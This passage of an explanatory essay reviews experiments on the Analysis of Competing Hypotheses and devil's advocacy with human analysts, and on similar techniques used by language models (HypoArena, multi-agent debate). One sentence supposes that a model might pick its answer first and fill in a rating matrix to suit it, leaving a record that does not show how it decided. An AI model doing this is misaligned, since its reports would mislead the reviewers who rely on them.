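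Step five decides the result using only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues illustrate the consequence with five items of evidence and two hypotheses, A and B. The table shows their ratings and adds a column of invented likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true.

| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
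|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Result | −2 | −1 | 6 |

Under ACH, B wins, because it has −1 against it and A has −2. A's four strong ratings count for nothing.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, gives the opposite answer. If the items are independent, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by every likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of about 86 percent. The two hypotheses would be equally probable only if item 5 were twelve times as probable under B as under A.

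### Where the tally goes wrong

Counting only penalties can be sound. A Bayesian could do it by giving a hypothesis no penalty for an observation it made certain, and a larger penalty the less probable it made the observation. The logarithm of a probability works this way, since it is never above zero. ACH's flaw is that it gives a hypothesis a score of zero both for evidence it predicted and for evidence about which it makes no prediction.

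This gives vague hypotheses an advantage. "Some combination of factors reduced sales" predicts so little that hardly any evidence contradicts it, so it will get neutral ratings and may well rank first. Hypothesis B in the table has a similar profile. A model that writes cautious, general hypotheses could score well on ACH without explaining anything.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that Heuer misapplied the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan is enough to refute. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, and a single observation seldom refutes a claim like "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

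The standard instructions for ACH also fail to define "consistent". An analyst might take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is now that the evidence is in, or simply how well the two seem to match. The two probabilities can be very different. Most bank robbers may own a mask, but few mask owners are bank robbers. A British defence ministry handbook is clearer, since analysts using it judge how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. But they then add up all the scores, including those from supporting evidence, which departs from Heuer's rule.

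Even analysts who agree about the evidence can get different results. Suppose that three of them think that five items weakly contradict A and that three items contradict B more strongly. All three analysts score A at −5. The one who uses −2 freely scores B at −6 and prefers A. The one who hardly ever uses −2 scores B at −3 and prefers B, while the third gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and gets a tie. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, print the first two verdicts the wrong way round, but their point stands.)

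Rating one item at a time can also hide evidence that matters only in combination. In the bookshop case, sales fell 20 percent after the tills moved, and they had also fallen 20 percent the January before. Neither fact alone contradicts the hypothesis that the move hurt sales. Together they count against it, because if sales fall by a fifth in January anyway, a harmful move should have made this year's fall bigger. A reviewer who fills in the two rows separately could give the layout hypothesis no penalty.

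The reverse problem is counting the same evidence twice. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found in 2020 that people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

Finally, ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before anyone looked at the evidence. An analyst could add them as an extra row, but the instructions don't include this, and a row that can subtract at most two points may be too weak.

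ACH can still pick the right hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give an example in which a background check suggests that a graffiti suspect is a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agrees, but a completely reliable informant says that the suspect belongs to a gang. If a reader assumes that these sources have a 75, 55 and 95 percent chance of being right, respectively, Bayes' rule makes gang membership 84 percent likely. A sample ACH matrix, using a version that weights ratings by reliability and relevance, gives the gang hypothesis −2.5 and the street artist hypothesis −4, so it also favors gang membership. A crude tally can be good enough when one piece of evidence is much stronger than the rest and the ratings reflect that.

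### A trial with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. They randomly assigned 25 to take a half-day ACH course and then use the method. The other 25 took the course after the experiment.

Each analyst estimated the probability that a prisoner came from each of four invented tribes. The researchers supplied the size of each tribe and the share of its members with each of 12 traits. For example, 10 percent of the Acanda tribe were under 40, compared with 90 percent of the Conda. The prisoner was under 40, used social media, did not practise a religion, and so on. The researchers compared the analysts' estimates with the answers from Bayes' rule, assuming that the traits were independent within each tribe.

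The published figures are enough to work out how ACH would score the problem. The table's last column is based on a hypothetical analyst who gives a tribe −2 on a trait when 10 percent of its members would match the prisoner, −1 when 25 percent would, and no penalty when 40 percent or more would.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the traits alone | Correct probability | ACH score |
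|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

An analyst who rated the evidence this way and followed the rule perfectly would end up with a four-way tie. A slightly stricter analyst, who also gave −1 at 40 percent, would put Dengo last on −9, although it is the second most likely tribe. Anyone who ignored the sizes of the tribes would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four, however well they weighed the traits.

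The task was therefore hard for ACH, partly because the tribes differed in size and so had unequal base rates. But unequal base rates are common outside the laboratory too.

The main measure was mean absolute error, the average gap between the probabilities an analyst gave and the correct ones. It was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. The p-value was .14, meaning that if ACH made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in seven.

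Both groups of analysts would have done better if they had ignored the evidence. Answering 25 percent for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13, and repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given about 0.10. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have given 0.33.

Much of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall. Each analyst's probabilities for the four exclusive possibilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the total averaged 154 percent in the control group and 177 percent in the ACH group. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100 percent (a correction discussed in a later section), the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

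Mandel and colleagues tested whether ACH helps analysts rank hypotheses, since a defender could fairly object that the method was never meant to produce probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was .29 with ACH and .24 without, a difference far too small to call a benefit.

This trial neither detected a benefit from ACH nor demonstrated harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error runs from −0.02 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with ACH reducing error slightly or increasing it by about half, but hard to reconcile with a large improvement on this kind of problem. Mandel and colleagues nevertheless warn that ACH can make assessments worse. Their strongest evidence is that inflated totals accounted for a larger share of the ACH group's error (73 percent, against 50 percent in the control group, p = .04), but that was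 one of several comparisons.

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. They rated how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe, and their ratings had an average correlation with a mathematical measure of usefulness of .68 with ACH and only .17 without. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p < .001). By going across each row, the analysts seem to have learned which evidence separated the hypotheses.

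However, that knowledge did not make their conclusions more accurate. In the control group, analysts who were better at judging the traits also gave more accurate probabilities (the correlation between skill and error was −.42). In the ACH group, the correlation was close to zero. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this result and want it replicated. They tentatively suggest that ACH gets people to compare the hypotheses on each item but then gives them a poor rule for combining the items. If that is right, a developer might do better to keep the matrix and drop the tally.

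The control group also had some structure. The researchers asked its members to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most telling evidence and say why they rejected the alternatives. Those instructions are a short critique protocol that a developer could paste into a prompt. The trial compared eight steps and half a day of training with roughly one paragraph of instructions, and the control group did at least as well.

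### How closely people follow the rule

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Their paper is a second look at the same trial, so it shouldn't count as a separate result against ACH.

Only five of the 25 ACH users relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Nineteen counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is more sensible than the rule they had just learned. Army intelligence officers in a 2007 study also resisted using ACH, even after training and repeated instructions.

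ACH users were more thorough in several ways. Twenty-three of the 25 considered all 12 traits, compared with 17 in the control group. Fifteen tested whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one in the control group. But only three ACH users used the base rates, compared with 13 in the control group. The matrix seems to have drawn attention away from information that didn't fit in it.

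Nine of 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would get about six right in either group. Twenty of the 25 ACH users had at least two tribes tied in their rankings, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Dhami and colleagues also checked whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, which Heuer designed it to correct. The control group showed little of this bias, as everyone in it considered all four tribes and only four people relied on supporting evidence alone. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets problems whose answers showed how they had weighed the evidence. About two thirds balanced evidence for and against, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 percent relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH recommends. The last group was the least likely to change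 its answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

Those researchers also tested the matrix layout alone, on 161 staff and students at a British university. People who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns. The experiment couldn't distinguish balanced reasoning from reliance on contrary evidence alone, so it is only weak evidence that the standard layout is not the best one.

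A language model will probably follow ACH more faithfully than these analysts did. A program can add up each column correctly and make sure the conclusion matches the total. That would prevent some human errors, but it would also enforce the scoring rule that most of the analysts were right to ignore.

### Other trials

The most favourable result comes from one of the smallest trials. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. (The team published the study in a journal in 2008, with Lehner as lead author.) Participants investigated the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa and chose among three possible causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or a gun captain planted a device.

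The evidence came in four rounds of 15 items. After each round, participants said how confident they were in each explanation. The researchers then tested whether that confidence predicted how strongly people rated the next round's evidence as supporting the same explanation. They treated a high correlation as a sign of confirmation bias.

Across all 24 people, ACH made no clear difference (the correlation was .28 with it and .36 without). It seemed to make a big difference for people with no experience of analysis, with a correlation of .19 for the seven who used ACH and .77 for the five who did not. Experienced analysts showed no benefit (.30 with ACH and .18 without). In both groups, people who used ACH were no quicker to give up the hypothesis they first favoured than people who did not.

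The result for beginners is weaker than its p-value of less than .001 suggests. The calculation counted each person nine times, so it treated seven people as 63 observations and five people as 45. The two groups also filled in the matrix at different times. ACH users rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 after reaching their final view. Rating evidence early might by itself protect people from bias. The researchers examined timing only among the experienced participants, for whom ACH had made no difference.

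One other result was mildly encouraging. When people not using ACH misjudged evidence that the researchers considered neutral, they treated it as support in 61 of 78 cases. ACH users made at least as many of these errors, but theirs were split about equally between counting the evidence for a hypothesis and counting it against.

Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so this trial could not measure accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel's larger experiment, which used the graffiti cases described earlier, could not measure it either. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates who did the task online. Before starting, each person gave a probability for every phrase that would appear in the evidence, such as "likely" or "completely reliable". The researchers could then check whether people's conclusions followed from their own reading of the evidence.

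ACH did not help on any of the study's measures. With or without it, people's two probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, and their conclusions were much less confident than their own readings of the evidence implied. Each case also had an otherwise identical version that swapped the claims about gang member and street artist, so a consistent person's answers should have swapped too. ACH users' answers were off from this by 22 percentage points on average and the others' by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

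ACH users also let worthless evidence affect their scores. Evidence from a source described as right half the time should count for nothing, but it moved the ACH scores about a third as much as perfectly reliable evidence did. The control group had no matrix, so this result can't show whether ACH made the problem worse. The ACH group also got a one-slide introduction and instructions as they went along, whereas Mandel's analysts had half a day of training.

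Three more trials had similar results. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. Their estimates were less coherent afterwards, but not significantly less accurate than a control group's.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a scenario suggesting that a suspect was guilty and let them ask for more evidence. Some had learned ACH, while the rest had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that might clear the suspect, and they reached similar views about his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. This trial is weak evidence of how ACH would work on people who are badly biased, because the comparison group was already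 looking for contrary evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that ACH does not bring large gains in these settings. The evidence that it does damage is patchier. It consists mostly of small differences in the wrong direction, with firmer signs that people neglect base rates and give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Mandel, Karvetski or both worked on several of these studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

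### What defenders of ACH can say

Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core SATs was much more favorable. Mandel and colleagues quote him as concluding that ACH had been "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". They call that conclusion unwarranted, and the trials available at the time support their criticism. Those trials included the battleship study, one with nine groups of three students who all used ACH, and one with 27 junior engineers, in which those using ACH did not consistently beat those using other techniques. The best evidence that ACH improves accuracy is still the pair of experiments from 2000 mentioned earlier, which had mixed results. The strongest trials were published after Coulthart's review.

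Small samples weaken some of the evidence both for and against ACH. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so Mandel's team could easily have missed a modest benefit. The battleship result, which is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, is less trustworthy for the same reason. Karvetski and Mandel had enough people to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and they found no benefit either.

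A more serious objection is that the tasks are artificial, because they supply a list of hypotheses and exact percentages for every clue. Real analysts get neither. They have to think of the hypotheses themselves, which is the first step of ACH, and a trial that supplies them all cannot measure how much the method helps people think of new ones. In the bookshop case, asking for a second explanation might have been enough to fix the answer.

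Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems when it does not help with neat ones. I doubt that argument would settle the matter for a sceptical reader, since a matrix might be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember. The battleship task was messier, with 60 items and conflicting experts, and ACH had mixed results. The CIA's guide says ACH is highly effective for large amounts of data, but it cites no evidence.

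Another defence of ACH is that it leaves an audit trail, an argument Gustafson makes for SATs in general. The analysts' written work gives this some support. All 25 ACH users left enough working for the researchers to compare their conclusions with the judgments leading up to them, while only 16 of the control group did.

But nine of the 25 ACH users reached a verdict that did not match their own revised matrix, whereas all 16 control analysts were consistent. Only one ACH user applied the ratings consistently across the evidence. The matrix would still have given a supervisor who read it something useful to challenge, but anyone who took a completed matrix as proof of careful reasoning would have been misled more than a third of the time.

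This matters for models too, because a model can produce a neat matrix in seconds. If it settles on an answer first and fills in the ratings to suit, the matrix doesn't record how it reached the answer. A simple check would be to have a separate model call fill in the ratings without seeing the draft.

Heuer also thought that ACH would help teams find exactly where they disagree. That is plausible, but the experiment with groups of students is poor evidence for it. Bias persisted in all nine groups and was stronger in the like-minded ones, and the experiment had no group without ACH for comparison.

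### Fifteen models with a library of techniques

The largest test of such techniques on language models is HypoArena, a benchmark that *Before the Action* introduced in July 2026. It contains 988 cases from six fields. The developers started with finished documents, such as research papers, accident reports and company filings, and used a model to remove the conclusions. The tested models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and support each with evidence or a plan for testing it.

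Fifteen models did this in two ways. In one, they answered directly, and in the other, they could choose from 12 skills adapted from SATs and run several in sequence, passing the results of each to the next. The 12 skills included ACH, devil's advocacy, brainstorming and an assumptions check. The developers did not publish separate results for each skill, so the test doesn't show how ACH alone affected the answers.

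Another model compared two sets of hypotheses at a time. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a statistical model turned the verdicts into ratings centred on about 1,500. With the skills, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12 to 21 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60 points, and its share fell from 72 to 57 percent. Nine of the 15 models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost zero.

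The correlation between a model's original rating and the change in its rating was negligible (−0.10), so a developer can't predict from a model's general ability whether the skills will help it.

The type of task seems to matter more. In HypoArena, a model submits one hypothesis in the three scientific fields (biomedicine, machine learning and social science) but can submit several in the three analytical fields (finance, IT operations and safety investigations). Averaging the published ratings separately for each type gives the following changes.

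| Model | Change overall | Scientific fields | Analytical fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| Average of all 15 | 0 | −25 | +25 |

Twelve of the 15 models got worse in the scientific fields, and 11 got better in the analytical ones. This may be because the skills mainly add breadth, which helps only if the model can submit more than one idea. RAND's readers similarly found that intelligence reports with SATs covered a wider range of outcomes. But the two types of field also differ in subject and source material, so the number of hypotheses may not be the explanation.

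The appendix describes one way the skills can backfire, which the developers call candidate compression. A model considers several plausible lines of inquiry in its intermediate analysis but leaves most of them out of its final submission. In an accident investigation, for instance, it might consider a worn valve, a confusing alarm and a skipped inspection, but submit only the valve. The developers noticed this in several of the logs they read, particularly when models used the skills. They did not count how often it happened or test whether it caused the lower ratings.

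ACH could plausibly encourage this, because it ends by ranking the hypotheses and preferring one. That is fine when someone needs a verdict, but it works poorly when the task is to give investigators a range of leads. A developer who wants breadth could tell the model to include every surviving hypothesis in its final answer, and have a program check that it did.

The gains are less certain than they look from the ratings. The same judge also marked each submission from 1 to 5, and on that measure the skills lowered the average mark of 12 models, left two unchanged and raised only one. Even Kimi K2.5, which gained the most in the head-to-head comparisons, fell from 4.08 to 4.02. The developers trust the comparisons more because nearly all the marks were above 4 and hardly separated the models. That is reasonable, but a real improvement of 88 rating points ought to show up somewhere in the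 marks.

Human experts made 1,500 comparisons of their own, and their overall ranking of the models closely matched the judge's. A second judge model produced a similar ranking. But both checks compared models with each other, and neither tested whether the judge was right about the effect of the skills. Using the skills also took more computing than answering directly, and the test had no comparison in which models used the extra computing without the skills.

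The judge rated the quality of the hypotheses, not their truth. It considered whether they were grounded in the case, insightful, well supported, varied, distinct and useful to an investigator. It compared the hypotheses drawn from the original documents anonymously with the others and did not treat them as the right answer. It could therefore prefer a set that left out the real cause of an accident to one that included it.

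## Assigning someone to disagree

In ACH, a reviewer treats every hypothesis alike. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against only the conclusion a group already favours, and doesn't need a matrix. A developer can reproduce this with one line in a prompt. The retail consultant who had to argue against the bookshop answer was a devil's advocate.

### Where an objection can come from

The term "devil's advocate" comes from an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In agencies and businesses, a manager assigns the role once the group has reached a provisional conclusion. The advocate looks for weak evidence, hidden assumptions and explanations the group passed over, and presents the strongest case against the conclusion. The group replies, then keeps, amends or drops the conclusion. The advocate doesn't have to propose an alternative.

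Dialectical inquiry, a method from business planning, does require an alternative. One side presents a plan and its assumptions, the other builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both before deciding. Cosier, a management researcher, thought groups might get the benefits without the rival plan. In the bookshop, a devil's advocate could simply object that one month of sales proves nothing about the tills. The opposing side in a dialectical inquiry would have to argue that sales always dip in January and that the owner should leave the tills where they are.

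Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. One example is a shop assistant who worked through the previous January and thinks the new layout is harmless. She might make the same points as a devil's advocate, but she believes them, and she may also know something her colleagues don't. Much of the research on assigned dissent is about whether the belief or the knowledge matters.

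The Catholic Church has tried both critics who were assigned to disagree and critics who already did. It abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

That story comes from Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), in which the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues against devil's advocacy. Nemeth does think groups need dissent. She told Behavioral Scientist, in the interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. If so, appointing a challenger might seem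 like a good way to ensure that every group has one.

### The attempt after the October 1973 war

American intelligence agencies tried assigning someone to disagree after a bad failure. On 4 October 1973 they judged a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, who had been director of central intelligence for about a month, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed to make challenging the consensus an automatic part of their work. In early 1974, one of his staff tried out the role of challenger at a meeting of China analysts.

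A formal proposal followed in November 1974, based on interviews with senior managers, most of whom opposed a permanent office. Some said that people in the role drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a counterargument that the agencies had no reason to believe. Another pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. The staff noted that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect.

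Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, wanted an outsider to do the job, someone who would see the problem differently because they did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. In February 1975, Colby's staff offered him a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers unusually important, controversial or dangerous to get wrong. No record shows that he acted on it.

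US intelligence agencies kept returning to the idea of assigning someone to disagree. In 1977 the CIA assigned a panel of senior reviewers to criticise selected reports, and within days of the September 2001 attacks it set up a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post. The agencies' debate about the practice had relied almost entirely on managers' opinions, while business schools were running experiments.

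### What devil's advocacy beat

Most of the early experiments compared devil's advocacy with the "expert approach", in which staff experts analyse a problem and recommend a plan. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, people received the expert material, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, on paper or videotape, and then proposed strategies for a company. They did not have to think up the critique themselves.

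Charles Schwenk pooled such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy led to better performance than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so. This is decent evidence that people do better with a recommendation and a critique than with a recommendation alone.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. Experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies used practising managers, so either the people or the setting could explain the difference. Companies that agree to try a method may also be unusually keen on it.

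Groups can also argue among themselves instead of reading a critique. In one experiment with middle managers whose careers were advancing quickly, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. They also questioned their own assumptions more, but their members were less willing to accept the group's decision. The two methods did about equally well.

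### When each member holds a different clue

A devil's advocate might also help a group share what its members know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has some information that nobody else has. The facts that everyone has point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the facts that each member alone knows.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four people must choose whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies through a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst choice.

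But one member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

Human groups find such tasks hard. On three such tasks, discussion raised average accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, but people who received all the facts at the start scored 60.4 percent. A 2012 meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spend much more time on facts everyone has than on facts only one member has.

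Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a group most needs help.

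A language model can play devil's advocate in a group of people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three job candidates. A third of the groups worked without a model. In the rest, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, nudge quiet members or argue for an alternative when a consensus seemed to be forming too early. It was not told which candidate was best.

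Groups working alone succeeded 15 times out of 46 (32.6 percent). Groups with a shared facilitator succeeded 26 times out of 46 (56.5 percent), and so did groups in which each member had a private one. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from devil's advocacy, because the model did all three jobs. Groups with a shared facilitator brought out an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups working alone. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups working alone could easily be chance, although they succeeded as often as groups with a shared facilitator.

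The scoring also makes the gain harder to interpret. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favored the right candidate.

### Why Nemeth warns against it

Nemeth's experiments compared devil's advocates with people who seemed to mean what they said. In the first, four people sat at computers separated by partitions and discussed how much compensation to award in an injury case. Each participant favoured a low award. The researchers wrote all the messages that appeared to come from the other three people. Two of the three agreed with the participant. In some groups the third argued for a high award, either apparently out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's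 advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helped people to know what the advocate believed. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each person suggested as many solutions as possible. One group heard a sincere dissenter. Others heard a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority, one who was known to believe the argument, or one whose real view was unknown. The dissenter and the advocates all followed the same script.

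People who heard the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than any other group. The benefit disappeared when the experimenter assigned the role of advocate, even if the advocate believed the position. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is acting because they can't change an actor's mind.

This is good evidence that the role weakens an argument's effect on people's thinking, but weaker evidence that devil's advocacy backfires. Nemeth describes more one-sided thoughts than with sincere dissent, but an advocate could be worse than a sincere dissenter and still be better than having no dissenter. Neither experiment measured accuracy, since an injury award has no correct value and a long list of solutions can contain many bad ones.

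Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested the two kinds of dissent together. They measured escalation of commitment, which means sticking with a losing course of action or putting even more into it. People first said how they would divide money between two options. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that both disagreed and had an advocate. Perhaps the role gave members permission to press real doubts, which members of a group that agreed would not have had.

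The table shows how much the comparison and the measure vary.

| Research | Comparison | Measure | Result for devil's advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | Expert approach | Performance on decision tasks | Better |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Decision quality | Better, with more friction |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Discussion without the role | Sticking with a losing course | Less of it, in groups that already disagreed |
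| Nemeth's first experiment | Sincere dissent | Balance of thoughts | More one-sided |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |

A 2023 review of three SATs concluded that research supports devil's advocacy but not ACH. It relied on experiments like those in the first two rows and did not cite Nemeth's. Its conclusion is compatible with her warning, because an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a real dissenter. A developer with only a draft and a prompt has no real dissenter, so the comparisons between an assigned critic and no critic look more relevant. But in many of those experiments the researchers supplied the critique and could include points that the participants had missed.

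### What this predicts for a model

An assigned objection is weaker evidence of error than a sincere one, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a group is 80 percent sure of its answer, or odds of 4 to 1. A sincere colleague objects to 60 percent of the group's wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. Her objection is three times as likely if the group is wrong, so it cuts the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57 percent, before she has given any reasons. A devil's advocate objects whether the group is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 unless the advocate's reasons change them.

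A model reviewing its own draft has the same information it had when writing it, so it has few new reasons to draw on. Instructing it to object should therefore produce plenty of objections without changing its judgment, unless the reviewer has information that the writer lacked. However, a model can overlook information it already has, such as the previous January's sales, and an instruction to attack the draft might lead it to use that information.

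A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat the instruction to disagree as evidence that the draft is wrong. That may be what happened when Zhang pressed models to switch their answers and they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

The prediction also depends on models playing their assigned roles. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that models don't always do this when arguing for or against political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make a model stop acting as a statement's charitable defender, but supporting facts did not make critics give up their role as completely. In self-review, a critic that keeps attacking a well-supported answer will raise false alarms.

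### Forced opposition between models

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) came close to testing the prediction directly. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately, read each other's arguments and then reply. Qian used three models from different developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) and had pairs of them debate 50 survey questions about politics and society.

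After the ordinary debates, Qian reran the next exchange from 300 points in them. In each rerun, Qian told one model to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering, and hid this instruction from the other model.

The partners reported disagreement in 76.0 percent of these cases, compared with 25.7 percent in the original debates. But they changed their answers in only 7.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent originally. This increase in changed answers is about four cases in 300, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

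This result suggests that Nemeth's explanation doesn't apply to models. She thinks people resist a devil's advocate because they know the advocate is acting. Qian's models weren't told this, and they still kept their answers. A simpler explanation is that the arguments contained little the models hadn't already considered.

Forced opposition did weaken Qwen's endorsement of its own earlier statement, which Qian measured on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.54 after forced opposition, compared with 6.26 after an ordinary reply and 6.76 after meaningless filler. So Qwen kept its answer but endorsed its reasons less strongly. On a question with a right answer, this shift might improve an overconfident model's calibration, but Qian did not test that.

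The study shows that models can argue more without changing their answers more. It can't show whether they should have changed them, because these were opinion questions and keeping an answer was not a mistake. A model might respond differently to an objection that exposes an arithmetic error.

Tone had a similar effect in the ordinary debates. Models told to be friendly strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the group, while models told to be hostile did so in only 10 to 19 percent. Yet models finished a debate with the same answer they started with more than nine times out of ten. A developer who reads a transcript full of sharp disagreement could easily think the models tested their answers much harder than they did.

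Models did sometimes change their answers when a partner raised something new. In one exchange, a model switched answers after its partner pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model had not considered. Qian suggests giving models different information or tools instead of relying on differences between the models, but leaves that for future work.

### Changes that happen without an opponent

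On factual questions, models change their answers much more often, but not always because of an opponent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions, once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the other copies' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

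| Condition | Answers changed | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

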